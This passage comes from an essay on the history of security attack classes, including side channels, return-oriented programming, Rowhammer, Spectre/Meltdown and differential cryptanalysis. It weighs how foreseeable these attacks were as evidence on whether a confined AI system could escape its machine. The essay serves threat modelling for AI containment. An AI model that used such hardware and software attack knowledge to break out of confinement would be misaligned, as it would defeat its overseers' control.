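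The Signal Corps then asked Bell for a fix but rejected it because it practically sealed the machine inside a case, where it overheated and was hard to maintain. Instead, the Corps warned commanders to control a zone 100 feet across around their communications centres. After the war the staff went home, the files were scattered or destroyed, and people forgot the problem. The CIA rediscovered it in 1951, on the same type of machine, when its staff read plain text a quarter of a mile down the signal line.

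The NSA and its predecessor then tested their other cipher machines and found that all of them radiated. On rotor machines, the voltage on the power line varied with the number of rotors moving. By about the late 1950s, the researchers had also found that a microphone in the room could pick up enough of the machine's sound to be useful. Reading secrets from power consumption was therefore an established idea in government decades before Kocher published power analysis in 1998.

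Even the wartime discovery had a precedent. *Side Channels*, a chapter of Ross Anderson's textbook on security engineering (2020), describes First World War field telephones that sent the return current through the ground. Both sides soon found that they could overhear each other this way, and by 1916 the armies had abolished such circuits within 3,000 yards of the front. Nobody seems to have applied the lesson to cipher machines until the spike appeared on the oscilloscope.

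From the 1960s, NATO governments spent billions of dollars a year on shielding against radio leaks. Anderson remarks that after the Cold War people began to realise that there had usually been nobody listening, but Soviet ships off Guam did pick up American military data, and embassies in hostile cities faced real eavesdropping. Defenders can model a channel and still misjudge how much it matters. Governments spent heavily on radio leaks that few attackers used, while most commercial cryptographers ignored running time.

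Smart card makers showed a similar failure of judgement. Anderson writes that they had known since the 1980s that information could leak through the power line, and had patented defences. Yet when Kocher published his statistical method for reading keys from power measurements, all the cards then on the market appeared vulnerable, and banks delayed introducing smart cards by two or three years.

Anderson also recalls that as a schoolboy in 1972 he used an IBM computer that made a nearby radio whistle. The whistle varied with the data the computer was processing, and a friend wrote programs that made it play tunes. It never occurred to them that anyone could use the effect for mischief.

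The facts needed for timing attacks were already known. Any programmer who wrote fast code knew that running time depended on the data, and Lampson had described in 1973 how to signal through a computer's workload. The most important missing step was to recover a whole key from a small leak by treating tiny, predictable variations in running time as a statistical signal. People outside government also had little motive to look for such attacks. The main public-key methods dated from 1976 and 1978, but before smart cards and online shopping there were few places where an outsider could time a secret calculation.

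A careful cryptographer in 1990 who listed what else an attacker could measure could have included time. They would have needed to do roughly what Kocher did to see that it deserved a high place on the list. We cannot tell whether someone in an intelligence agency had already done this, because the public history has gaps.

### Running a program without adding any code

Return-oriented programming began as a way around a defence. In the classic buffer overflow, the attacker sends a program too much data, and the excess overwrites the *return address*, a value stored in an area of memory called the stack that records where the program should resume when its current subroutine finishes. The attacker replaces this address with the location of instructions contained in his own data, and the program runs them. Defenders responded with a rule known as W⊕X ("write xor execute"), under which a program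 can write to a piece of memory or run instructions from it, but not both. The attacker can still get his instructions into memory, but the processor won't run them.

The rule does not stop the attacker from choosing the return address. He can point it at instructions already in memory, such as a function in the C library (libc), a collection of standard routines that nearly every program loads. This older method, called return-into-libc, seemed to limit the attacker to calling whole existing functions.

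Return-oriented programming chains together fragments of a program's existing code, each a few instructions long and ending in a "return". A return instruction normally ends a subroutine by taking the next address from the stack and jumping to it. An attacker who controls the stack can write a list of fragment addresses there, and each fragment's return will then jump to the next fragment on the list. To add two numbers, the list would point to fragments that load the first number, load the second, add them and store the result. The list is only data, and every instruction that runs is part of the legitimate software, so the attacker never breaks the rule against executing data as code.

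Return-oriented programming builds an attack from short instruction sequences already present in legitimate code, so blocking injected code does not prevent it.

Shacham (2007), in *The Geometry of Innocent Flesh on the Bone*, showed that this method is as powerful as injecting code. He combined fragments into *gadgets*, each of which does one useful job. The slides for *Return-oriented Programming*, a 2008 talk at the Black Hat hacking conference, list gadgets for moving data, arithmetic and logic, control flow, and calls to the operating system. A system that can read and write memory, calculate, and choose its next step according to a result is *Turing-complete*, which means that, given enough time and memory, it can carry out any calculation that an ordinary computer can.

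The least obvious part was controlling which step comes next. A return-oriented program does this with gadgets that change the attacker's position in the list, so the chain can skip or repeat steps, much as an ordinary program does with jumps. Shacham also relied on a peculiarity of the x86 processors in most personal computers. Their instructions vary in length, and a jump into the middle of one makes the processor interpret the remaining bytes as a different instruction. A library therefore contains many usable fragments that its programmers never intended.

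Shacham's result meant that defenders could not make the rule effective by removing dangerous functions from the library, because an attacker could build what he needed from the remaining code.

### From a mailing list to a theorem

The main idea had been public for ten years. In *Non-executable stack patch* (June 1997), a programmer using the name Solar Designer discussed his change to Linux that stopped programs from running instructions on the stack. He told other Linux developers that an attacker could get around it, probably best by return-into-libc, and that it was by no means a complete solution to buffer overflows. He had also foreseen that an attacker might return to a single instruction found in the program. One particular one-byte instruction, likely to be present in almost any program, could have switched the protection off, and he had designed the patch to prevent that.

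Two months later, Solar Designer (1997) posted a working demonstration of return-into-libc to Bugtraq, a mailing list where researchers disclosed vulnerabilities. *Getting around non-executable stack (and fix)* presents the fix before the exploit and notes that Linux developers had discussed the method months before.

Others quickly extended the method. In January 1998 Rafal Wojtczuk (also known as Nergal) described two general ways to bypass the patch in *Defeating Solar Designer's Non-executable Stack Patch*. *Defeating Solaris/SPARC Non-Executable Stack Protection* (McDonald, 1999) applied the approach to a different operating system and processor. *Re: non-exec stack* (Eldredge, 2000) quotes a poster who by May 2000 had linked several library calls into one attack and said he had not seen anyone else do it on an x86 machine.

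In 2001 Nergal explained in the hacker magazine *Phrack* how to chain many calls to existing functions, using small pieces of existing code only to move the stack along between them. On AMD's new 64-bit processors, programs normally pass the first few values to a function in the processor's registers (its small internal storage slots), so an attacker could no longer supply them just by writing to the stack. Krahmer (2005), in *x86-64 buffer overflow exploits and the borrowed code chunks exploitation technique*, used fragments of existing code to load the registers first. The defenders' assumption that an attacker who cannot add code can only call existing functions had therefore already failed, and it would be reasonable to date the attack class from 2005 instead of 2007.

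Even the classic buffer overflow depended partly on the victim's own code. Bratus and colleagues point out in *Exploit Programming* that the program's copying routine writes the attacker's data over the return address, and the program's return instruction then jumps to the address the attacker supplied. Readers who concentrated on the injected instructions could easily overlook this.

Shacham later co-wrote *Return-Oriented Programming* with Roemer, Buchanan and others. The paper describes the method as a generalisation of return-into-libc and acknowledges that researchers already knew W⊕X was not foolproof. Thomas Dullien, a security researcher with long experience of writing exploits, gives academia less credit. In *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability* (2017), he refers to academia's "re-invention and popularization" of return-oriented programming. He argues that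 practitioners build up folklore that they rarely publish, partly because they have little incentive to, and that academics consequently duplicate their work.

The public record supports part of this, as the fragments, the chaining and the purpose were all in print by 2005. It is harder to check whether practitioners also knew that the fragments could perform any computation, because unpublished knowledge leaves no dated record. They had little need to prove it, since an attack on a real program needs only enough fragments to run one command or turn off one protection.

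The proof mattered a great deal to defenders. W⊕X looks like a nearly complete defence that needs some patching if return-into-libc is an awkward trick that works with a few functions, but it only makes attacks harder to write if fragments of existing code can compute anything. Making attacks harder is still useful, and Solar Designer said in February 1998 that there was a reason to use his patch even though attackers could bypass it. But by the time Shacham published, Intel, AMD and Microsoft had built W⊕X into their products.

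For return-oriented programming, the missing piece was clearly the generalisation. Attackers had the facts from 1997, and every new protection gave them another reason to look. Academic researchers lacked that motive for most of the following decade, and Dullien dates their serious interest in exploitation from Shacham's work. A defender who read Solar Designer's messages in 1997 could have predicted that attackers would reuse existing code, and could reasonably have guessed that the pieces they reused would get smaller.

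Understanding the general principle also helps predict the next attack. After 2007, some researchers proposed defences that looked for the unusually frequent returns in return-oriented programs. In *Return-Oriented Programming without Returns*, Checkoway, Davi and colleagues responded by building chains from other instructions that behave like a return, and these chains were also Turing-complete. Dullien thinks defenders could easily have predicted that most early countermeasures would fail. He blames the failures on treating each technique separately instead of asking what a program can do once an attacker has pushed it outside its intended states.

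## Were Rowhammer and speculative-execution attacks foreseeable?

Timing attacks and return-oriented programming work even on hardware that meets its specification. Rowhammer works because memory chips sometimes fail to keep the data stored in them. In speculative-execution attacks, the processor gives every program the documented results but also leaves undocumented traces. A software designer who reasoned perfectly from the documentation would have missed both Rowhammer and speculative-execution attacks.

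### How reading one row of memory changes another

A computer's main memory stores each bit as electric charge in a tiny cell, and the cells are arranged in long rows. To read any cell, the chip has to *activate* its whole row, draining the row's charge into a buffer and then writing it back. Charge also leaks away, so the chip recharges each row about every 64 milliseconds.

Manufacturers fit more memory on a chip by making the cells smaller and packing them closer together. Eventually the cells were so close that activating one row moved a little charge into or out of the cells next to it. One activation does no harm, but if a program activates a row enough times before the neighbouring row is recharged, a cell there can gain or lose enough charge to turn a 1 into a 0, or the reverse. An activation takes roughly 50 nanoseconds, so more than a million fit into the 64 milliseconds between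 recharges.

Ordinary programs rarely come near that number, because the processor keeps recently used data in a small, fast store called the *cache* instead of fetching it from the memory chip again. An attacker has to get around the cache. Hammering the rows on both sides of the target usually flips more bits than hammering only one side.

Yoongu Kim, Onur Mutlu and colleagues published the first thorough study of Rowhammer, *Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them*, in 2014. According to their later summary, *RowHammer* (2016), they tested 129 memory modules made between 2008 and 2014 and found errors in 110, the earliest dating from 2010. In the most sensitive chips, activating a memory row 139,000 times was enough to cause an error. A short program with no special privileges could cause these errors on real computers.

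### What the chipmakers knew

Kim's team was studying what goes wrong when memory cells shrink, not looking for an attack. Mutlu (2023) recalls in *Retrospective* that his group began this work in 2010 and built its own equipment for testing chips. The group already knew that reading flash memory, the kind in USB sticks, can disturb nearby data, and wondered whether main memory had the same problem. In 2012 Mutlu and three of his students finished calibrating the equipment at Intel.

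Mutlu acknowledges that some people in the industry already knew about the effect by then. Daniel Gruss, a security researcher at Graz University of Technology, told Slate in 2015 that chipmakers such as Intel had filed patents on countermeasures in 2012 but had taken little part in public discussion of security. Academic reviewers were also slow to see the work's importance. One conference rejected the paper in 2013, and when another accepted it the next year, two of the six reviewers voted against it.

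Kim's team wrote that with some engineering effort the errors could probably give an attacker control of a computer, but left that work to others. Mark Seaborn, an engineer at Google, and Thomas Dullien took it on in *Exploiting the DRAM Rowhammer Bug to Gain Kernel Privileges* (2015). They attacked the *page tables*, in which the operating system records which parts of physical memory each program may use. A program cannot normally edit its own page tables, since it could then give itself access to all of physical memory.

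Their program first made the operating system create so many page tables that they filled most of the computer's memory. It then hammered a row to flip a bit in one of them. A page-table entry contains a memory address, so the flipped bit made the entry refer to a different location, very likely one that held another of the program's own page tables. The program could now write to that table and, through it, reach all of physical memory. The attack depended less on luck than one might expect, because the same cells tend to flip each time and the program could search for a useful one before beginning the attack.

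They found bit flips in 15 of the 29 laptops they tested, though they warned that the sample was not representative. They also broke out of Native Client, a Google system that inspected a program's instructions before running them and rejected any that could do harm. A bit flip after the inspection could turn a safe instruction into a harmful one. Checking every instruction therefore doesn't show that a program is secure unless the memory holding the instructions is also shown to be reliable.

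Seaborn and Dullien suspected that chipmakers had treated Rowhammer only as a reliability problem. They had seen no public discussion of its security risks except in the paper by Kim's team. Yet security researchers had known for years that a random memory error could defeat a protection. In 2003, Sudhakar Govindavajhala and Andrew Appel heated a computer's memory with a lamp until bits flipped, which let them escape from a Java virtual machine, software meant to confine the programs it runs.

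By 2012, memory engineers knew that a program could flip bits, and security researchers knew what an attacker could do with flipped bits. Seaborn and Dullien thought that more public disclosure might have led someone to connect the two sooner. Making the connection required no new theory, but it did require facts that the chipmakers had mostly kept to themselves.

### Twelve years of fixes

Computer makers first responded by recharging memory more often. On one laptop, Seaborn and Dullien needed under five minutes to flip a bit before an update and almost 40 minutes after it, which they thought was probably due to faster recharging. Chipmakers then added circuits that detect hammering and recharge the threatened rows, and claimed that the next generation of memory, DDR4, was free of the problem. In 2020 a team including Mutlu refuted this by hammering many rows at once to get past the protection.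 Memory cells had also kept shrinking, and Mutlu wrote in 2023 that about 10,000 activations could flip a bit in the newest chips if nothing prevented it.

Rowhammer also affects DDR5, the generation after DDR4. In September 2025, researchers at ETH Zurich and Google published Phoenix, an attack that flipped bits in all 15 DDR5 modules they tested, all made by SK Hynix. The DDR5 standard includes a stronger protection that lets the memory chip request extra time from the processor to recharge threatened rows, but Sims reports in *New Rowhammer attack can grant kernel-level control on Nvidia workstation GPUs* that processors had yet to implement it.

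Researchers have also extended Rowhammer to the memory on graphics cards. In July 2025 a University of Toronto team flipped bits on an Nvidia card to make AI models less accurate, according to *GDDRHammer et GeForge* (2026). Nvidia advised customers to turn on error correction, which stores extra bits with the data so that the hardware can repair small errors.

On April 2, 2026, two teams used bit flips on a graphics card to take control of the whole computer. One of their attacks, GDDRHammer, produced 64 times as many flips as earlier work. A third attack followed a day later and, according to Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026), worked even with a setting that blocks the other two. By September, Amir's *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected* (2026) had reported on GPUThor, which undermines Nvidia's advice to rely on error correction.

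By the test for a new attack class, all of these are new techniques within a class that researchers described in 2014. Sims found no report of criminals using Rowhammer. Still, chipmakers have had this channel in their threat models for more than a decade and have not closed it. A defender can therefore foresee an attack and remain exposed to it if the weakness comes from the dense packing of memory cells that makes the product worth buying.

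### How discarded work leaves a trace

A processor can take several hundred clock cycles to fetch a value from main memory. Instead of waiting, modern processors use *speculative execution*. When the next step depends on a value that has not arrived, the processor saves its current state, predicts which way the program will go, and starts on the predicted instructions. It keeps the results if the prediction is right, and otherwise discards them and restores the saved state. In one test in *Spectre Attacks* (Kocher, Genkin and colleagues, 2018), the processor ran more than 188 instructions ahead. Paul Kocher, the lead author, also published the timing attack in 1996.

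The discarded instructions may have loaded data from memory, and the processor does not remove that data from the cache when it discards their results. A program can tell whether data is in the cache by timing a read, since reading from the cache is much faster than reading from main memory.

An attacker can use this to recover a secret. Suppose the secret is a single byte, a number from 0 to 255. The attacker arranges for the discarded instructions to read the byte and then load one of 256 locations in memory, chosen by the byte's value. The processor throws away the byte, but the chosen location stays in the cache. The attacker then times a read of each of the 256 locations, and the fast one reveals the byte. Lipp, Schwarz and colleagues (2018) tried this with the value 84 in *Meltdown*, and only location 84 was fast.

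Spectre and Meltdown differ in how they get the processor to read the secret in the first place.

In the simplest version of Spectre, the attacker exploits a safety check in the victim's program. Suppose a program holds a list of 16 items and returns the one a user asks for, after checking that the requested number is no higher than 16. The attacker makes several valid requests, until the processor predicts that the check will pass. He then asks for an item far beyond the end of the list, at a position where the program keeps a secret. While the processor waits for the length of the list, it predicts that this request is valid too and reads the secret. It soon detects the mistake and discards the result, but if the program then uses the item to look something up elsewhere in memory, that lookup has already left a trace in the cache.

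The program in this example contains no mistake, and anyone who checked it line by line would approve it. Kocher and colleagues ran the attack on Intel, AMD and ARM processors, and wrote a JavaScript version that ran in Chrome and read the browser process's private memory. Another version of Spectre trains the processor to jump to a useful fragment of the victim's code, an idea they took from return-oriented programming.

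Meltdown lets an ordinary program read the memory of the *kernel*, the core of the operating system. For speed, operating systems used to include the kernel's memory in every program's range of addresses and relied on the processor to block access. Vulnerable Intel chips fetched the forbidden data while still checking permission, and the next few instructions could use it before the check cancelled them. An attacker could therefore write a program that requested the kernel's data directly, then recovered it from the trace those instructions left. On Linux and Mac computers, the kernel's range included all of physical memory, so the attacker could also read other programs' data, such as passwords saved in Firefox. Lipp and colleagues read up to 503 kilobytes a second, with errors in 0.02% of the data. Their attack failed on AMD and ARM chips, though they thought a faster version might work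 there.

According to Kocher and colleagues, people had mistakenly assumed that a processor's wrong predictions had no consequences for security, because the processor undoes their results.

### The warnings before 2017

In 1995 Olin Sibert, Phillip Porras and Robert Lindell published a study of Intel's 80x86 processors, the family used in most personal computers. They listed features and known errors that could undermine a secure system. They also argued that people examined hardware protections far less closely than software, and that this gap became harder to justify as chips grew more complex. Hackaday's *Spectre and Meltdown Attackers Always Have the Advantage* (2018) mentions a paper from the early 1990s, probably this one, that warned about loading data into the cache across privilege boundaries. This most important warning was therefore about as old as the vulnerable chips, since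 Intel began selling processors that run instructions out of order in 1995.

Research on the cache advanced separately. Around 2005, several cryptographers showed that a program could recover another program's encryption key by watching which parts of the cache it used. In 2007, others recovered keys by watching the part of the processor that predicts branches. In 2014, Yuval Yarom and Katrina Falkner published Flush+Reload, a much more precise way to detect what another program had loaded. Lipp and colleagues used it in Meltdown to read the trace their attack left in the cache. They write that industry and scientists had known for more than 20 years that processor optimisations could endanger secure software, and had accepted this as a necessary evil.

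By 2016 researchers were getting close to speculative-execution attacks. *Using Undocumented CPU Behaviour to See into Kernel Mode and Break KASLR* (Fogh and Gruss, 2016) showed that instructions for loading data early could reveal where the kernel's data was in memory, but not the data itself. This defeated KASLR, a protection that hides the kernel by placing it at a random location. In May 2017 Gruss offered Linux developers a fix, *KAISER - do not map kernel in user mode*, which removed almost all of the kernel's memory from each program's range of addresses.

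Anders Fogh, Gruss's co-author in 2016, then tried the attack that would become Meltdown. In July 2017 he reported in *Negative Result* (Fogh 2017) that he had tried to read kernel memory from an ordinary program. He had the right idea about how the attack might work, and he found that the processor kept executing instructions after a forbidden read, but his experiments never recovered the data.

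### Who found Meltdown and Spectre

Jann Horn, a 22-year-old researcher at Google's Project Zero, had already succeeded when Fogh published. The Taipei Times (2018) reports that he discovered both Spectre and Meltdown in April 2017. *Reading privileged memory with a side-channel* (Horn, 2018) gives June 1, 2017 as the date he reported them to Intel, AMD and ARM, which kept them secret while working on fixes.

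The Graz team found Meltdown in early December. Moritz Lipp, Daniel Gruss and Michael Schwarz each wrote their own test at home on a Sunday, two days after deciding to try the idea, according to a Wired article that l33tdawg (2018) reposted as *How So Many Researchers Found a 20-Year-Old Chip Flaw*. The website that announced the attacks also credits Werner Haas and Thomas Prescher, of the German company Cyberus Technology, with finding Meltdown separately. It credits Horn and a group led by Kocher with discovering Spectre independently of each other. Kocher's group learned only after reporting their work that it overlapped with Project Zero's.

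The Graz team's discovery was not fully independent. Lipp and colleagues say that conversations with Fogh at two conferences in 2016 ultimately led to it, and that they started investigating because of the activity around KAISER, their own modest patch, after Horn's report. Large companies were suddenly working hard to get the patch into Linux, and Schwarz told a reporter that the team could think of only one explanation, that the companies knew of a much more serious attack. The team worked out the attack themselves, but they had a strong hint that there was something to find. No one has reported that Kocher's group had such a hint, so the best evidence for simultaneous discovery is that Kocher and Horn both found Spectre.

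Chance is a poor explanation for the timing. If the field had been equally likely to find the flaw in any month since 1995, one discovery in 22 years would imply about a 3% chance of another in the following eight months (1 − e^(−8/264)). That rate is uncertain because it rests on a single event, but the attacks had very probably become much easier to find by 2017.

Fogh gave his own explanation in *Behind the scenes of a bug collision* (cyber.wtf, 2018). He compares research on processors to mapping an uncharted world. Most of this research is academic and gets published, so researchers start from the same map, see much the same edge of known territory, and follow the same paths. By 2017, published work included Flush+Reload and several ways of locating the kernel, so asking whether one could also read the kernel's memory was a natural next step.

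More people were also looking for hardware flaws. Mutlu thinks Rowhammer drew many security researchers into studying how processors work inside, by showing them that flaws in ordinary chips were widespread and exploitable. The attacks had also become more useful to attackers. Spectre and Meltdown are most dangerous when the attacker can run code on the victim's processor, which was rare on a personal computer in 1995. By 2017 web browsers routinely ran strangers' programs, and cloud companies rented space on the same machine to unrelated customers.

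The graphics-card attacks of April 2026 seem to be a second, weaker example of simultaneous discovery. TechRadar's *Rowhammer attacks have crossed into GPUs and threaten full system control* describes three teams working independently, but the Toronto team had shown where to look nine months earlier, and researchers often agree to publish on the same day.

Publishing a new class of attack leads more people to study it. In November 2018, ten months after Spectre and Meltdown became public, Schneier on Security's *More Spectre/Meltdown-Like Attacks* reported that researchers had found seven more attacks by systematically working through the possibilities.

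### What specialists could have predicted

Rowhammer and the speculative-execution attacks count against the claim that new attack classes are unforeseeable in any strong sense. Nobody in the 11th century could have explained Yudkowsky's air conditioner, but in 2012 some people knew that hammering memory could flip bits, and others knew how to exploit a flipped bit. A specialist in 2016 could have predicted that speculative execution would leak something important, and Fogh more or less did. The people who found the attacks were very good, but they built closely on published work.

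Most defenders, however, were not specialists and could not have become specialists by reading manuals. Kocher and colleagues point out that the attack depends on undocumented behaviour that differs between processors, so nobody could tell whether a piece of code was safe on all of them. A hospital or bank that bought servers in 2010 could have followed every recommendation and still been vulnerable. For confining a capable attacker, most defenders' inability to know this matters more than whether a few people in Graz might have guessed. An attacker does not need ideas beyond human reach if it can take published research a few steps further before the defenders do.

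Fogh's negative result also shows that a failed attack can be misleading. He was a skilled specialist with the right hypothesis, testing a vulnerable kind of machine, and when he published, Horn had had a working attack for about three months. Seaborn and Dullien likewise noted of the laptops they tested that a test can show that a machine is vulnerable, but not that it is safe. So a claim that experts tried and failed to break out of a system gives less assurance than it seems to, particularly if they had only a few weeks.

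KAISER is the best evidence on the other side. The Graz team designed it to stop programs from locating the kernel, before they knew that anyone could read the kernel's memory. It blocked nearly all of Meltdown because a processor cannot fetch data early from memory the program has no address for. A defence that removes access, instead of recognising a particular attack, can therefore stop attacks its designers never imagined. But KAISER did nothing against Spectre, in which the victim's own program reads memory it is allowed to read.

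## What can the history of attack classes not tell us?

The public history of attack classes consists almost entirely of successes, because most researchers publish nothing about attacks that fail. Anders Fogh's 2017 write-up of his failed attempt to read kernel memory is an exception. The history also leaves out most of the systems that withstood attack, and whatever spies and criminals found and kept secret. These gaps distort estimates of how many attack classes remain undiscovered and how likely a capable attacker is to break a particular well-built system.

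### Failures, survivors and names

Unpublished failures make attackers look more reliable than they are. By the strict count, researchers have found twelve new classes since 1972. They may have made 30 serious attempts to find new classes or 3,000, and the published papers would look the same either way. To estimate the chance that a determined attacker breaks a given machine, we would need the number of attempts, which nobody has collected.

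The history also leaves out systems that held, which makes attackers look stronger too. The 2023 post *POC || GTFO culture as partial antidote to alignment wordcelism*, by a writer who goes by lc, argues that nobody notices the large company that doesn't suffer a ransomware attack, and that outsiders call security standards horrific even though online banking works nearly all the time. But we can't count every unbroken system as a success for defenders, because many have never faced a serious attacker.

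Rewards for novelty inflate the number of classes. A researcher who announces a new class may get a conference talk and press coverage, while one who shows that it is a variant of an attack from 1998 gets much less. This mostly affects the loose count, because the strict count leaves out many of these claims.

Attackers and researchers pay most attention to valuable targets. In *Look What You Made Us Patch*, Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026) tracked 90 zero-days that attackers exploited in 2025. Large technology companies were the most frequent targets, followed by makers of security products. Academic researchers also prefer widely used products, since a flaw in an Intel processor matters to far more people than a flaw in a railway signal controller. Rare and purpose-built systems, such as a computer built to confine an AI system, therefore look safer than they are and may have classes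 of weakness that nobody has looked for.

### Proof of concept or get out

Hackers say "PoC or GTFO", which roughly means "show a proof of concept (a working demonstration of an attack) or go away". In the post, lc defends this norm and argues that security looks worse than it is because nobody is paid for an exploit that fails. Warnings raise the demand for security researchers, and people soon forget the ones that came to nothing. Inexperienced hackers also underestimate defenders, so they describe attacks that sound convincing but fail on a small detail that a careful engineer chose on purpose.

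The post gives Rowhammer as an example of an attack that usually fails in practice. This is partly right, because criminals seem to ignore Rowhammer, perhaps because they have easier methods. But researchers have taken control of real computers with it. A capable attacker confined to one machine might have no easier method, so Rowhammer's rarity in crime is weak evidence about that case.

Demonstrating a known attack corrects people's understanding of it but doesn't reveal the next one. In an imagined 1980s conversation in the post, someone warns the developer of fingerd, the network service that the Morris worm later attacked, that an oversized message could overwrite the program's own instructions. The developer makes those instructions read-only. The two have identified the right weakness, but the real attack overwrites the return address, so the fix is useless. If the critic had spent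 eight weeks building a working attack, both would have understood this and stopped the program from running instructions on the stack. lc concedes that an attacker who invented return-oriented programming early would still have got in.

The norm also fails when a demonstration would come too late. Cryptographers began preparing for quantum computers when the largest number anyone had factored with a standard quantum algorithm was 15. One reviewer who broadly supports the post would not want a misaligned superintelligence built as a proof of concept, and suggests a milder rule of either giving a proof of concept or admitting that you are unsure.

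### The attack that IBM kept quiet

Secret discoveries affect the inference in the opposite direction, because attackers then know more than the published record shows. The TEMPEST signals were one such secret, and the best-documented case in the mathematics of ciphers is *differential cryptanalysis*.

The Data Encryption Standard (DES), which IBM designed and the US government adopted in 1977, scrambles each 64-bit block of a message in 16 rounds. Each round mixes in some bits of the secret key and then looks up the results in eight small tables called S-boxes. An analyst who doesn't know the key can't follow a message through the rounds.

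Differential cryptanalysis follows the difference between two messages. Mixing in the key flips the same bits in both, so their difference stays the same. Suppose part of one message is 1010 and the same part of the other is 1000. A key of 0110 turns them into 1100 and 1110, which still differ only in the third bit.

The S-boxes change the difference, but they produce some output differences more often than others. *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (Coppersmith, 1994) gives an example in which 32 pairs of inputs share the same difference and eight of them produce the same output difference. An even spread over the 16 possible output differences would give two. The analyst works out a likely trail of differences through the rounds, has a great many pairs encrypted, and looks for one whose final difference matches the prediction. That pair reveals information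 about the key.

Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, at the Weizmann Institute in Israel, worked on differential cryptanalysis from 1988. In *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems* (1990), they broke an eight-round version of the DES cipher in a few minutes on a personal computer. The full 16-round cipher held up surprisingly well, and almost any change they made to its design made it much weaker.

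Don Coppersmith, who had worked on DES, later explained why. The IBM team had known about the method by 1974 and called it the "T attack". They chose the S-boxes so that no output difference could occur for more than eight of the 32 pairs, so the chance of following the trail through any one S-box is at most 1/4. They also arranged the connections so that a trail must pass through at least 1.6 S-boxes per round on average. An attacker has to match about 12 rounds, or 19.2 S-boxes, so at most one pair in roughly 360 billion (4^19.2) would follow the trail. Biham and Shamir's best attack on full DES needed about 160 trillion messages chosen by the attacker and encrypted on a machine that held the secret key. Coppersmith considered this infeasible.

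The designers kept their design rules secret. Coppersmith writes that, after discussions with the National Security Agency, they decided that publishing the rules would reveal the method and weaken the United States' lead in cryptography. Outsiders noticed the secrecy and suspected a hidden trapdoor. Designers who did not know the method built weaker ciphers. For example, in 1988 Bert den Boer used some of the same ideas to break the first version of FEAL, a cipher from the Japanese company NTT, with at most 10,000 chosen messages.

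Differential cryptanalysis, a powerful method, existed for about 16 years before anyone published it, so anyone dating it from the open literature would have placed it around 1990. Other powerful methods may also have gone unpublished. In *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard*, Biham and Shamir (1993) report that they asked Coppersmith whether this was the strongest attack on DES his team knew, and he refused to say.

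The case also supports defenders more than a simple story about secrecy would. DES resisted the attack because its designers already knew about it, and an outsider who trusted the cipher in 1985 would have been right without knowing why. But the designers' knowledge had limits. They required that no single output bit of an S-box be close to a linear function of the inputs. In 1993 Mitsuru Matsui published linear cryptanalysis, whose best approximation combined four output bits, and the next year he used twelve workstations to recover a DES key in fifty days. Its short key, which critics had called a weakness from the start, finally ended DES. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, built a machine that found a key in 56 hours by trying keys one after another.

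### What stays hidden now

The same gap affects the modern record of attacks. Maddie Stone, a researcher at Google's Project Zero, wrote in *The State of 0-Day in-the-Wild Exploitation* (2021) that each zero-day caught in use is "the failure case for attackers". The known zero-days are therefore the ones attackers failed to keep hidden, and the best attackers presumably fail less often.

Defenders detected and disclosed 58 zero-days in 2021, more than double the previous record. *A Year in Review of 0-days Used In-the-Wild in 2021* (Stone, 2022) attributes most of the increase to better detection and more disclosure. Apple and Google's Android team had just begun to label flaws that attackers were already using, and without those labels the public would probably never have heard of 12 of the 58.

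Stone considered only two of the 58 to be novel, one for the sophistication of its exploit and the other for using only logic errors to escape a protected environment. The rest resembled publicly known vulnerabilities. This is decent evidence that most attackers don't need new classes, but weaker evidence that they have none, since defenders probably recognise familiar methods more easily than unfamiliar ones.

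A drop in recorded attacks can mean that defences are working or that attackers have become better at hiding. Browsers accounted for less than 10% of the zero-days of 2025, far below their share in 2021 and 2022. Charrier and colleagues think both explanations apply, but they can't say how much each contributed.

### Estimating what nobody has found

Biologists can estimate how many frogs live in a pond by catching some, marking and releasing them, and later catching a second batch. If a quarter of the second batch carry marks, the first catch was probably about a quarter of all the frogs. *The Undiscovered* (Geer, 2015) proposed using this method, called *capture-recapture*, to estimate how many vulnerabilities a piece of software contains.

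Suppose two research groups search separately for attack classes. The first finds 20, the second finds 15, and 5 are on both lists. The second group found 5 of the first group's 20, or a quarter. If it also found about a quarter of all attack classes, the total is about 60 (20 × 15 / 5). Together the groups know 30 different classes, so about 30 would remain undiscovered. With such small numbers, Geer recommends adding one to each of the three counts and subtracting one from the result, which gives 55.

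The estimate depends heavily on whether the groups search independently. Suppose there are 60 classes, but both groups attended the same courses and own the same instruments, so both search only the same 30. The second group will then find about half of the first group's 20 classes, and the formula will give a total of 30. It would give the same total if there were 3,000 classes in the part neither group searched.

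| How the groups search, with 60 classes in all | Classes in common | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| They divide the field between them | 2 | 150 |
| They search independently | 5 | 60 |
| They look in the same places | 10 | 30 |

Epidemiologists have the same problem when they estimate the number of cases of a disease from two registers. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* states that the estimate is too low when the sources overlap and too high when they tend to record different cases, and it recommends using at least three sources. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country* quotes the further point that, even with three, nobody can directly test whether two sources are independent.

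Security researchers seem to look in the same places. According to *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023), outside researchers rediscover severe vulnerabilities in Chromium and Firefox, which earn larger rewards, more often than less severe ones. Several famous attack classes also had more than one discoverer. Jann Horn and Paul Kocher's group found Spectre independently, and Biham and Shamir rediscovered differential cryptanalysis, which IBM already knew about. If researchers searched independently, so much overlap would suggest that few classes are left. But they read the same papers and chase the same rewards, so the overlap may show only that they have found most of the classes in the areas they search.

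The number of possible attack classes may not be fixed. Prompt injection could not exist before people built language models that follow written instructions. A Microsoft researcher warns in *Estimating Hidden Bug Count* that the article's method for estimating undiscovered bugs covers only known kinds, since nobody could count cross-site request forgery bugs before someone had thought of the attack. Spring (2023) argues in *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* that the supply of individual vulnerabilities is essentially unlimited in practice.

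### From human attackers to a superhuman one

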